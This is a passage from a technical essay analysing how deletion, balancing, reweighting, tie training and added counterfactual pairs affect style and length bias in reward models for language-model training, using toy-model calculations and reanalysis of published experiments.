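The loss of accuracy is much clearer than the residual bias. Accuracy fell in all four categories, and the average fell from 84.5% to 78.4%. In the Chat category, the first model ranked the worse answer higher in 1.7% of items, and the second did so in 7.8%.

Filtering out lists accounts for almost all of this loss. According to Zhang and colleagues, bold text appears in fewer than 2% of answers, and lists are about 20 times as common. A filter for bold text alone would delete fewer than 4% of the pairs, or at most about 2,900, even if no two bold answers fell in the same pair. The paper doesn't report training a model with only those pairs removed.

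A result from the Skywork collection suggests that a deletion of this size can be harmless. Liu and colleagues removed about 5,000 of their 82,000 pairs because the prompts overlapped with RewardBench. When they retrained two reward models on the rest, the average RewardBench scores rose from 92.5% to 93.1% and from 93.8% to 94.3%. They didn't choose the pairs by style, so this isn't a test of debiasing. But it shows that a developer can remove one pair in sixteen without losing accuracy, so the objection that deletion takes too much data is weak when the format is rare.

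Deleting only the pairs in which exactly one answer had a list would have kept more data. Zhang and colleagues also deleted pairs in which both answers had one. In the toy model these pairs have no effect on $w$, so deleting them only loses information about quality. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many there were. If lists occurred independently in the two answers, deleting 57% of pairs would imply that about 34% of answers had lists, with a list in just one answer in 45% of pairs and in both answers in 12%. Some prompts call for lists more than others, so the true share with two is probably higher, and the narrower rule would then have kept at least 8,500 more pairs. However, two answers with lists can still differ in the number of items, and a reward model could learn from such pairs to prefer the longer list.

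### The missing control

Deletion changed several things at once, and any of them could have lowered accuracy. The second model was trained on 43% as many pairs as the first, so one pass in batches of 128 took about 240 steps instead of about 560. The mix of prompts also changed, because language models tend to write lists when a user asks for steps, options or comparisons, and the filter removed those requests along with the lists. The second model's reward training data contained no answers with lists, but some RewardBench items had lists in both answers.

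An easy control for dataset size would be to train a third model on 30,800 pairs drawn at random from the full 71,600, ignoring format. If its average came out near 78%, the smaller dataset and shorter training would explain the loss. If it stayed near 84%, the loss would have to come from which pairs the filter removed. A fourth model, trained on the filtered pairs for more passes until it had taken 560 steps, would show whether the second had merely stopped too early. Zhang and colleagues report neither run, so we can't tell from their result whether deletion removes too much data or the wrong data. Adding more pairs without lists would solve the first problem but not the second.

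Training on less data doesn't necessarily make a reward model less accurate. Liu and colleagues cut the Skywork pool of about 378,000 pairs to about 80,000, and the average RewardBench score rose from 91.8% to 92.5% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 92.6% to 93.8% for a 27-billion-parameter one. They chose the 80,000 pairs for quality, however, so the result doesn't show how a random cut would affect accuracy.

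Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a more relevant experiment in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They added another 12 million uncurated pairs to the training set, and the reward model did no better than the one they had started with. If adding ordinary pairs helps so little, removing them should do little harm, which suggests that the content of the deleted pairs is the cause. This inference is weak because a dataset of 71,600 pairs is far smaller, so each pair may matter more.

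Part of the original accuracy may also have come from a preference for length rather than real ability. Zhang and colleagues removed the RewardBench items in which only one answer had bold text or lists, but not those in which the better answer was simply longer. Answers with lists tend to be long, so deleting them from the training data may have weakened a preference for length that had raised the score. UNMASK's automatic search found such length cues in RewardBench 2. Zhang and colleagues do not measure length bias for either model, so this explanation is a conjecture.

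### How few missed pairs can restore the bias

Zhang and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They started from the dataset without bold text or lists and added a small number of pairs that favoured one of these formats. In each new pair, the chosen answer used the format and the rejected answer was a copy with the format removed. They trained a separate model on each mixture.

The paper gives the amount of added data only as a percentage and doesn't make clear what it is a percentage of. The base could be the 71,600 pairs before deletion or the smaller set left afterwards, which would hold about 30,800 pairs if the filter removed 57%, as it did in the other experiment. The larger base is probably the right one, because it gives round numbers: 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 pairs. The table gives both readings.

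| Added share | Pairs, base of 71,600 | Pairs, base of 30,800 | Bold win rate, bold pairs added | List win rate, list pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 100 | 43 | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 250 | 108 | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 500 | 216 | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | 431 | not reported | 79.5 |

On the larger base, the first 100 list pairs raised the win rate by 20.5 points, and the next 900 raised it by only 8 more. For bold text, the first 100 pairs made no measurable difference, and most of the increase came between 250 and 500 pairs. Each mixture was run only once, so it is unclear whether that jump would recur.

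In the toy model, so few pairs can matter because the new pairs all favour the format and the filtered dataset has no one-sided pairs to oppose them. The loss on $m$ such pairs is $-m \log \sigma(w)$, which keeps falling as $w$ grows, so no finite weight minimises it and $w$ increases until training ends. The effect depends on the number of biased pairs and how strongly each one raises the weight, and hardly at all on their share of the whole dataset.

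Pairs missed by a real filter would push the weight up less than injected pairs do, because the structured answer loses some of them. At $w = 0$, an injected pair pushes the weight up by 0.5. If the structured answer wins 65.5% of the missed pairs, as in the Skywork count, the average push is $0.5 \times (0.655 - 0.345)$, or 0.155. It would take about 320 missed pairs to match the initial push of 100 injected pairs. The deletion removed about 40,800 pairs, so a filter that missed 0.8% of that number could have left enough one-sided pairs to raise the list win rate to around 70%. If the smaller base is the right one, 140 missed pairs, or 0.3%, would be enough.

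These figures are rough, and a real filter probably has more room for error. Two natural answers differ in content as well as format, so the model can learn part of the label from the content. The injected pairs also closely resemble the audit pairs, because Zhang and colleagues made both by stripping a pattern from an answer. A list stripped of its markers can read clumsily, so the model may have learned in part to score clumsy text lower, which would show up in the audit as a preference for lists.

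In natural data, a few examples nonetheless produced a strong bias. At most about 2,900 of the 71,600 original pairs contained bold text, yet the model trained on the full set preferred the bold answer in 89.0% of audit pairs. Lists may have contributed, because the deletion removed both formats together.

Given this sensitivity, the win rates close to 50% after deletion suggest that the filter caught nearly all the lists of the kind the audit tested, but the win rates don't show whether it caught other kinds. A program that looks for hyphens and numerals at the start of a line will miss a list written within a sentence or one that marks its items with "firstly" and "secondly". If the developer uses the same program to find answers for the audit, the audit will miss those lists too, and the filtered model may keep an undetected preference for them.

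### The same figures in a later paper

The DIR paper, published a year after Zhang and colleagues' work, seems at first to confirm that deletion makes reward models worse. It compares its own method with an ordinary reward model, one trained after removing format-biased examples, and Zhang and colleagues' two-part model, which scores quality and format separately. The filtered model again does worse on RewardBench, and the paper concludes that naive removal harms the model's ability to learn.

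But the DIR paper's figures for the filtered model match the earlier paper's to the decimal: win rates of 49.0 and 52.5, and accuracies of 92.2, 64.4, 75.5 and 81.4. The figures for the ordinary model and the two-part model also match, making 18 identical numbers in all. Independent training runs would not agree so exactly. By far the most likely explanation is that the DIR paper reused the earlier numbers, though it doesn't say so.

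The later paper's description of the experiment doesn't match these figures either. It names Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model, whereas the earlier work used Llama 3. It also describes a training set with 0.7% injected bold pairs and 1.4% injected list pairs. When Zhang and colleagues injected those amounts into their filtered data, the win rates were 83.0% and 80.0%, and the 89.0% and 92.5% in the later paper come from their run on natural data without injection. The two papers therefore provide one measurement of what is lost by deletion, from one training run. The later paper's comparison between deletion and its own method is also unreliable, because the models seem to differ in base model and training data.

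### Filtering for label quality

Developers also delete preference pairs for other reasons, most often because they doubt that the label is right or that the model would learn anything from the pair. This quality filtering checks whether the chosen answer is really better, while bias filtering checks only whether an answer contains a certain feature. The first Skywork collection and its successor were built by quality filtering, and both improved accuracy, but neither selected pairs by format or length.

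Even after a perfect judge has removed every labelling mistake, a reward model can still give weight to spurious features such as length or structure through the leakage that Moya and colleagues describe.

A quality filter can also introduce the biases of its judge. For most of the first collection, Liu and colleagues relied on ArmoRM, the reward model that preferred bold text in 98% of the stripped pairs. ArmoRM had rated five answers to each prompt, and the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers formed the pair. Liu and colleagues ranked these pairs by the average rating of their two answers and kept the top 30% for maths and for coding and the top 10% for everything else. If ArmoRM's preference for bold text affected its ratings here, it influenced both which answer was labelled as better and which pairs were kept. The one bias they noticed was that ArmoRM often rated a small language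 model's answers above those of larger models, and they subtracted a fixed amount from the small model's ratings to restore the order they expected.

For a set of safety prompts, they kept only the adversarial pairs that an earlier version of their reward model already ranked correctly. This protected the model's general accuracy, which had fallen when they included the other pairs. The same rule would be harmful if applied to style. If the reward model always ranked structured answers first, the rule would keep the 655 pairs that the structured answer won and discard the 345 that it lost, leaving only pairs that support the bias.

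The first collection relied on more than filtering because it included 8,504 pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset whose rejected answers look good but contain errors. The reward models trained on it still showed the large gap between easy and hard comparisons on RM-Bench reported in the previous section.

For the second generation, Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs and kept 26 million. People first checked a small set of labels under a strict protocol, using search engines to check facts and running code to test programs. Language models then judged more pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts. In the last stage, the team kept a pair only if its label agreed with both a reward model trained only on the human-checked pairs and at least one other judge.

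Human annotation mattered most in this process. In a trial on one round of it, filtering by language models without human examples raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 over the starting model. Liu and colleagues suggest that the language models may not have been good enough judges. A judge with the same stylistic preferences as the original labeller would also tend to confirm the labeller's mistakes. In a separate trial, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers produced a gain of 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 for those who followed the full protocol.

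All the standard models of this generation were trained on the same 26 million pairs, so differences between them come from the base model. The table shows their accuracy on RM-Bench when both responses have the same style, and the gap in accuracy between the easy and hard comparisons.

| Base model | Normal accuracy | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 78.0 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 83.4 | 33.3 |
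| Qwen3, 4B | 84.7 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 85.7 | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 79.9 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 84.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 95.0 | 10.5 |

The smallest model still loses more than 35 points when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and the losses of the two 8-billion-parameter models differ by a factor of two. Curation alone therefore doesn't determine how much style bias remains. A weak model may rely on style because it can't find the error, and the base models may start with different preferences. In either case, a developer can't assume that every reward model trained on a dataset certified as free of bias will be unbiased.

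Liu and colleagues took the 14 million discarded pairs, swapped the chosen and rejected answers where their judges had disagreed with the label, and added them to the training data of the Llama 3.1 8B model. The model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8% to 88.6%, and the gap between easy and hard comparisons on RM-Bench fell from 10.5 points to 4.1. Adding the swapped pairs had also helped at every stage of the process in an earlier version of the dataset.

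In the toy model, swapping labels can lower the weight more than deleting pairs does. Suppose careful judges find that 100 of the 655 wins for the structured answer were mistakes. If the developer deletes them, the count becomes 555 to 345 and the weight falls from 0.64 to 0.48. If the developer swaps the labels, the count becomes 555 to 445 and the weight falls to 0.22, because each corrected pair pushes $w$ down. By the definitions used here, swapping labels is active debiasing. The Skywork result isn't a clean test, since the swapped pairs also made the dataset larger and the judges didn't choose them for their style. But the extra data can't be the whole explanation, because adding 12 million pairs with their original labels brought no improvement.

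## Balancing, reweighting and tied pairs

Deleting every one-sided pair removes the evidence both for and against a feature. A developer can instead delete only the surplus pairs on the more common side. In the toy model, the structured answer wins 655 of the 1,000 one-sided pairs and loses 345. Dropping 310 of the wins at random leaves 345 on each side, so the loss is smallest at $w = \ln(345/345) = 0$. With these 690 pairs, any move away from zero raises the loss, whereas after full deletion $w$ stays at its starting value.

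Reweighting has the same effect without discarding any pairs. If each of the 655 wins has a weight of 345/655, about 0.53, the loss is again lowest at $w = 0$. The estimate of $w$ is then as precise as one from about 900 unweighted pairs, whereas deletion leaves only 690.

### When the better answers have the feature

Both methods assume that the surplus of wins is spurious. Suppose instead that readers care only about quality, and that the better answer wins 80% of the time whatever its format. If the structured answer is better in 758 of the 1,000 pairs, it will win about 655 of them, the same count as before. If the reward model also has a weight $v$ for quality, the structured answer leads by $w + v$ when it is better and by $w - v$ when it is worse. The best fit to the original pairs is then $v = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$ and $w = 0$, with no reward for structure, because quality explains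 the whole imbalance.

Balancing makes this fit worse. It cuts the structured answer's wins from 606 to 319 where that answer is better and from 48 to 25 where it is worse, while losses stay at 152 and 193 respectively. The log-odds of a structured win fall by the same amount in both groups, $\ln(655/345) \approx 0.64$, so $v$ is still 1.39 but $w$ is now −0.64. The reward model therefore always ranks a structured answer below an equally good unstructured one.

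In general, balancing subtracts 0.64 from the weight structure would have had if quality were taken into account. If readers had the slight taste for lists from the earlier example, worth 0.20, and quality explained the rest, the balanced weight would be −0.44. The error is largest for the reward models that judge quality best. A model that can't detect quality ends at $w = 0$ after balancing, because structured answers win half the time and it can't adjust for differences in quality. If readers have no taste for lists, a model that judges quality perfectly ends at −0.64.

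Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, the paper that preceded *Selective Tie Learning*, derive a formula that gives the same sign. When the feature is equally common in chosen and rejected answers, and there is one feature of each kind, the weight on the spurious one is proportional to

$$-\,\Sigma_{sc}\,\mu_c$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average quality lead of the chosen answer and $\Sigma_{sc}$ is the average product of the two differences, in quality and in the spurious feature. Both are positive if structured answers tend to be better, so the weight is negative. In natural data the imbalance in the feature contributes a positive term that can offset this one, and balancing removes only the positive term.

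A developer could avoid the problem by grouping pairs with the same difference in quality and balancing each group separately. This is feasible for maths and code, where a program can check whether an answer is right. For ordinary chat, it requires an unbiased measure of quality, which the reward model was supposed to provide.

### Three changes to the data in 2023

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested balancing on length, along with two other changes to the training data. They used three datasets: WebGPT, with human votes on long answers to questions; Stack, with technical answers ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, with dialogues in which a language model was prompted to write one good reply and one poor one. The longer answer was chosen in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD.

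To balance a dataset, Singhal and colleagues sorted pairs by the difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens. For example, if the chosen answer was 20 tokens longer more often than it was 20 tokens shorter, they dropped pairs where it was longer until the counts matched. Their second method, confidence-based truncation, is based on the idea that a minority of easy pairs may cause the bias. They trained a reward model, recorded how far it scored the chosen answer above the rejected one over several passes through the data, and trained a new model on the half of the data where this lead was small. The third method adds pairs. It takes the rejected answer to a prompt, labels it as chosen, and pairs it with a good answer to a different prompt, which is labelled as rejected because it is off topic.

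They trained reward models from Llama-7B, which was small even then, and trained policies against them with the reinforcement learning algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The correlations in the table are between score and length among eight answers to the same prompt. The last column gives the percentage of comparisons in which simulated judges, built from OpenAI models, preferred the policy to the one trained on unmodified data.

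| Dataset | Training data | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Tokens after PPO | Preferred to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Unmodified | 61.5 | 0.72 | 230 | – |
| WebGPT | Balanced | 52.6 | −0.13 | not reported | not reported |
| WebGPT | Truncated | 58.8 | 0.67 | 141 | 44 |
| WebGPT | Random pairs added | 62.5 | 0.35 | 139 | 49 |
| Stack | Unmodified | 70.0 | 0.55 | 257 | – |
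| Stack | Balanced | 61.9 | −0.09 | 148 | 57 |
| Stack | Truncated | 59.5 | 0.31 | 244 | 44 |
| Stack | Random pairs added | 72.6 | 0.37 | 256 | 58 |
| RLCD | Unmodified | 80.0 | 0.67 | 94 | – |
| RLCD | Balanced | 73.1 | 0.62 | 82 | 44 |
| RLCD | Truncated | 77.2 | 0.57 | 97 | 50 |
| RLCD | Random pairs added | 80.0 | 0.43 | 112 | 44 |

Balancing removed the correlation on two datasets but lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points on all three. On WebGPT, the balanced model did worse than a rule that always picks the longer answer, and little better than guessing. Some of the loss probably comes from giving up length as a clue. The slightly negative correlations on WebGPT and Stack are what we would expect from the quality example if the longer answers were somewhat better, but they are small enough to be due to chance.

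Balancing worked best on Stack. The average length of the policy's answers fell from 203 tokens to 148 during PPO, and the judges preferred these shorter answers to the standard policy's 257-token answers in 57% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues caution that such judges may favour longer answers, which would make this result more impressive.

On RLCD, the correlation barely changed. Singhal and colleagues suspect that reward models rely too much on a small set of easy pairs. Across their datasets, the longer answer won in most of the pairs that the model got right with most confidence, and the shorter answer won in most of those it confidently got wrong. A length bias would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't explain why the bias would persist in a set where length no longer predicts the label. A simpler possibility is that the preferred replies in RLCD contain more specific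 details. A reward model could learn to value detail even from pairs of equal length, and it would then tend to score longer answers higher because they have room for more of it.

Adding random pairs was the only change that kept accuracy intact. It also offsets the length difference in the data, although Singhal and colleagues didn't design it for that. In the original pairs, the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one by some average amount $D$. The added pairs reverse the roles, so the answer labelled as chosen is shorter by $D$ on average. With one added pair for each original pair, the average difference in length is zero. Later methods that borrow answers from other prompts build on a similar construction.

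However, a lower correlation did not reliably produce shorter answers. On Stack, adding random pairs cut the correlation from 0.55 to 0.37, but the policy's answers only shortened from 257 tokens to 256. On RLCD, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.43 while the answers grew from 94 tokens to 112.

### Why average lengths can mislead

The second Skywork collection shows a similar pattern without any balancing. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* reports that the chosen answers are shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707), yet a standard reward model's scores on RM-Bench correlated with length at +0.53.

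A few very long rejected answers can produce such averages. Suppose the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer in nine pairs out of ten and 1,290 tokens shorter in the tenth. The chosen answers are then 84 tokens shorter on average, as in the Skywork data, even though the longer answer wins 90% of the time. The Bradley–Terry loss depends on every pair, and one extreme pair may not outweigh nine ordinary ones. The binning used by Singhal and colleagues avoids this error because it compares wins and losses at each difference in length.

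The correlation doesn't establish a bias either, because the longer answers in RM-Bench also contain more information. The benchmark labels which answer is correct but not which version of a correct answer people prefer, so we can't tell from it how much of the correlation reflects quality. The Skywork result does show that a developer can't certify a dataset as free of length bias by comparing two averages.

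### What a tie does to the weight

Balancing changes the mix of existing comparisons. Tie training leaves them as they are and adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in the spurious feature, with a coin toss to decide which answer counts as chosen. Averaged over the two outcomes of the toss, the loss on a tie in the toy model is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(w) + \log\sigma(-w)\big]$$

This loss has its minimum, $\ln 2$ (about 0.693), at $w = 0$. Its slope is $\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(w/2)$, which has the same sign as $w$, so a tie pushes any nonzero weight towards zero and leaves a zero weight unchanged.

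If the developer adds 1,000 ties to the original 1,000 pairs, the structured answer wins about 500 of them. The totals become 1,155 wins and 845 losses, and the weight falls from 0.64 to

$$w = \ln\frac{1155}{845} \approx 0.31$$

With 9,000 ties it would be 0.06. It never quite reaches zero, because the original imbalance is still in the data.

Halving the weight would not change the pattern win rate in the toy model. It would change a policy's behaviour, though less than one might hope. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that structured 20% of its answers before training would structure about 85% at the optimum, compared with more than 99% without ties.

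The main argument for ties over balancing comes from the case where structured answers really are better. The original fit already had $w = 0$ in that case, and ties would leave it there, whereas balancing moved it to −0.64.

This advantage depends on readers finding the answers equally good, as Moya and colleagues assume. If readers slightly prefer lists, as in the earlier example, labels assigned by coin toss don't reflect that preference, and enough tied pairs would remove it from the model along with the bias. Using human votes on the same pairs would fix this, because they would pull the weight towards 0.20 instead of zero.

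Imperfect rewriting causes a subtler problem, because a list turned into prose may read a little worse than the original. If the reward model correctly scores every rewritten answer 0.2 lower for clarity, random labels will push $w + 0.2$ towards zero, and so $w$ towards −0.2. Moya and colleagues show in simulations that near-ties still work when the remaining differences in quality are small and unrelated to the spurious feature. Rewriting errors that always make the same format read worse don't meet that condition.

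### The theory and the hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues prove a general version of the toy result for log-linear policies trained with DPO, as long as the score differences stay small. Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs in the training set and $1-\alpha$ the share of ties. Let $a$ be the mean squared difference in the spurious feature within ordinary pairs, and $b$ the same quantity within ties. If the spurious features vary equally in all directions, ties shrink the weight on them to at most this fraction of its former size:

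$$\frac{\alpha\, a}{\alpha\, a + (1-\alpha)\, b}$$

In the toy example $\alpha$ is one half and $a = b = 1$, so the formula gives 0.50, and the exact calculation above gives 0.49. Ties with a stronger contrast reduce the weight more. If $b$ is five times $a$, a training set with 30% ties cuts the weight to about a third.

Because the two answers in a tie have the same quality, ties don't directly shrink the weight on quality. In simulations with five quality features and five spurious ones, the quality weights moved towards the values they would have had without the spurious features.

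The test on a language model used an invented task in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct reads about a traveller and two hotels and chooses one. Price, distance, star rating and suitable amenities determine which hotel is better. Seven other attributes, including street number, lobby size and number of employees, are irrelevant but were almost perfectly correlated with quality in the 5,000 training pairs. Moya and colleagues trained the model with DPO on these pairs alone, and then with tied pairs added to make up 30% of the training set. They tested it on new pairs with the same correlation, with no correlation, and with the correlation reversed.

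Some ties worked better than others. In informative ties, two hotels were nearly equal in quality, and one, picked at random, received the best value for every irrelevant attribute while the other received the worst. In uninformative ties, the irrelevant attributes still followed the small remaining difference in quality.

| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
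| Ordinary pairs only | 92.25 | 74.00 | 64.20 |
| With uninformative ties | 91.20 | 81.85 | 76.90 |
| With informative ties | 92.40 | 82.85 | 86.70 |

Informative ties raised accuracy by 22 points in the reversed test and did not reduce it when the correlation held. Adding more ties had diminishing returns. In a separate series with five random seeds, accuracy in the reversed test rose by 11 points when ties made up 10% of the training set (about 560 ties) and by 22 points when they made up 50%.

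The gain in the middle column is less certain because the paper's accuracy figures for ordinary training without correlation are inconsistent. The overall figure is 74%, but the separate figures for cases where the first or the second hotel was better are both higher, and an average of the two can't be lower than both. If the separate figures are right, overall accuracy is between 74.5% and 77.8%, and the gain from informative ties is between 5 and 8 points.

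These results show that ties can weaken a preference that a language model has learned from correlated data, but the setting was favourable. Moya and colleagues knew the irrelevant attributes and could set them at will, which nobody can do with the length of an explanation. They also trained a policy directly with DPO, without a separate reward model. Their linear analysis covers separate reward models as a special case, and they confirmed the analysis in a simulation with five items, but they leave natural preference data for future work.

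Ties also can't correct raters' mistakes. A reply in the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper, concedes that if the labels only reward answers that look good after careful inspection, ties can't teach the model to do more than that. They can only reduce its reliance on easier ways of looking good.

### Choosing the ties that matter

Every tie adds training time, but many barely change the model. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues show that a tie pushes the model harder the more the model's scores for the two answers differ, and has no effect if the scores are equal. In the toy model at $w = 0.64$, a tie whose answers differ in the feature by twice the usual amount pushes the weight more than three and a half times as hard.

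This suggests a rule that takes little compute. The developer trains a model on the ordinary pairs, scores both answers in each candidate tie, and keeps the ties with the largest gaps between the two scores. Moya and colleagues prove that this is the best rule on average among those that use only the gaps, provided that the spurious differences in the pool of ties follow a normal distribution with the same shape as in the training data. A second rule, which takes more compute, also estimates how each tie would change the influence of the rest of the training data. This matters because a tie that lowers one spurious weight can indirectly raise another, and so increase the total reliance on spurious features. Both results are exact only for small additions. In their experiments, which included language models, both rules needed fewer ties than random selection to reduce spurious reliance by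 about the same amount.

The candidate ties are the same kind of pair that a bias audit uses. A developer who trains on the audit pairs needs new pairs to test the trained model, preferably rewritten by a different method.

### Weights computed from a benchmark

Ties and balancing both require the developer to know which feature to target. *Patterning in Practice* computes a weight for each existing pair from a benchmark that reveals the bias, without naming the feature in the training data. It starts from a reward model trained on the unmodified pairs and samples many slightly different versions of its network weights, favouring versions that still fit the data well. For every version it records the loss on each training pair and on each part of the benchmark. The susceptibility of benchmark loss $\phi$ to training pair $j$ is

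$$\chi_j(\phi) = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi,\; \ell_j - L\big]$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss on that pair, $L$ is the average training loss, and the covariance runs over the sampled versions. Suppose the versions that fit a certain pair unusually well tend to do badly on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The susceptibility of the hard loss to that pair is then positive, which means that giving the pair more weight would make the hard loss worse. The developer specifies a target, in this case a lower loss on the hard comparisons and a higher loss on the easy ones. A matrix calculation turns the target into one weight per pair, and the developer trains a new reward model with those weights.

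*Patterning in Practice* applied this to Gemma 2 9B and the second Skywork collection. The first target used the losses on the easy, normal and hard comparisons, and the second split each of these into five domains. The figures are averages over five seeds.

| Pair weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
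| From 3 benchmark losses | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| From 15 benchmark losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With the first target, the gap between easy and hard accuracy shrank from 45 points to 17. The gain on the hard comparisons almost equalled the loss on the easy ones, and accuracy at equal style fell slightly. One would expect this if the new weights reduced the reward for style and left the model's ability to detect errors roughly unchanged. The second target slightly improved overall accuracy on RM-Bench but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by more than 4 points. Neither target helped on RewardBench 2, which is the better guide to other uses because the method drew its weights from losses on RM-Bench. Some of the loss on RewardBench 2 may be harmless, because style cues can raise scores there too.

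The first set of weights also made accuracy collapse on safety prompts that the model should answer. Because each weight belongs to a particular pair, the researchers could trace most of the collapse to a small class of training pairs and confirm the cause by ablation. This led them to the second target, which treats such prompts as a separate domain. A collapse caused by a penalty in the loss would have been harder to trace.

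Weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma also reduced the bias of the 2-billion and 27-billion versions, and had a partial effect on Llama 3.1 8B. A developer could therefore compute the weights once on a small model and reuse them for a larger one of the same family.

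## Adding pairs that contradict a named bias

Reweighting can only use comparisons that the dataset already contains. A developer who knows which feature to target can also create new pairs in which the answer with that feature loses. These pairs provide direct evidence against the feature, and about a thousand can be enough to change an already trained reward model. The method can overcorrect, because such pairs keep lowering the feature's weight after it has reached the right value.

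### From an old pair to a new one

Bharadwaj and colleagues started from the second version of the Skywork collection and checked both answers in each pair for the target feature. They used GPT-4o to check for structure, jargon and vagueness, and a token count to check for length. They selected pairs in which neither answer had the feature and told GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They left the chosen answer unchanged and kept it as the preferred one. For example, if the original pair contained a good plain explanation of inflation and a poor one, the new pair contains the good one and a version of the poor one full of economists' jargon.

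The label should still be correct as long as the jargon hasn't improved the poor explanation. In every new pair, the answer with the jargon is the rejected one.

The selection step is harder to follow for length. Under the paper's labelling rule, the longer answer in a pair has the feature and the shorter one doesn't, so there could be almost no pairs in which both answers lack it. The paper doesn't explain how the pairs were chosen for length.

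For structure and jargon, Bharadwaj and colleagues also added 250 pairs from Chatbot Arena, which collects users' votes on chatbot answers. They sampled these pairs so that the feature was about as common as in the original training data, to keep the fine-tuning data from drifting too far from ordinary preferences. They then fine-tuned four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, that had already been trained on the Skywork data. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and made three passes over 500 to 1,000 pairs for each feature. The Skywork data is so large that 1,000 pairs are little more than 1% of it.

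### What the new pairs changed

The average miscalibration rate over the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. RewardBench scores barely changed. The table gives the results for each feature in percentage points.

| Feature | New pairs | Arena pairs | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
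|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 1,000 | 0 | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | 750 | 250 | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | 1,000 | 0 | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | 500 | 0 | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | 750 | 250 | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

The average improvement came entirely from vagueness and jargon. Over the other three features, miscalibration rose by 1.7 points on average, with rises from 12.6% to 17.3% on structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% on sycophancy. Before fine-tuning, the models chose structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic ones less often. The new pairs made them choose both less often than before, which is overcorrection. The intervals are wide, so either rise could be due to chance. But skew fell on all five features, and a fall makes miscalibration worse if the model didn't already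 favour the feature too much.

The models' rate of choosing longer answers moved considerably closer to people's, but the models didn't agree with people much more often. They chose the longer answer in about 45% of pairs, down from 60.1%, compared with 33.7% for people. If every changed verdict went from the longer answer to the shorter one, people agreed with the new choice in 9.3 points of the 15.2-point change and disagreed in the other 5.9, so 61% of the switches were correct. People preferred the shorter answer in 66% of pairs, so switching verdicts at random would have worked about as well. For jargon, the same calculation gives 83% correct, and people preferred the plain answer in 79% of pairs.

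These figures suggest that fine-tuning lowered the reward for each feature regardless of context and did not teach the models when the feature was useful. This helps a great deal if people nearly always dislike the feature, as with jargon, but much less if they often like it.

Truncation may also have weakened the result for length. Fine-tuning cut off inputs at 512 tokens, but the average Skywork answer and its prompt together have more than 600. In many pairs, the extra text may have fallen after the cutoff, which would have left little difference in length to learn from.

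Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 new pairs for each. Miscalibration fell by 3.6 points for length, 15.1 for jargon and 17.9 for vagueness, while RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9% on average. Halving the number of length pairs did not change the result for length, so adding more is unlikely to help.

The study shows that a developer can weaken a preference for jargon with almost no loss of general accuracy. It doesn't show that adding pairs works better than deletion, because it doesn't compare the two. It also has no control model fine-tuned on the same number of ordinary pairs.

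### How many pairs to add

The toy model shows how overcorrection depends on the number of pairs. Each opposing pair adds one loss to the structured answer's original 655 wins and 345 losses, so after $m$ of them the best-fitting weight is

$$w = \ln\frac{655}{345+m}$$

With 310 opposing pairs, wins and losses are equal and $w$ is 0. With 1,000, $w$ is about −0.72, and the reward model gives a structured answer a 33% chance of beating an equally good plain one. The slope of the loss on an opposing pair is $\sigma(w)$, which is positive for every $w$, so training on the pair always lowers the weight. Ties with random labels stop changing the weight, on average, once it reaches zero.

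The right number depends on what people prefer. Let $h$ be the share of individual votes that go to the answer with the feature when people judge counterfactual pairs. The weight that matches their taste is $\ln\big(h/(1-h)\big)$. If the feature has $W$ wins and $L$ losses in the original data, setting the two weights equal gives

$$m = W\,\frac{1-h}{h} - L$$

For the 1,000 pairs in the example, the rule gives these numbers:

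| Votes for the structured answer | Opposing pairs to add |
|---|---|
| 33% | 985 |
| 50% | 310 |
| 55% | 191 |
| 65.5% | 0 |
| 74% | −115 |

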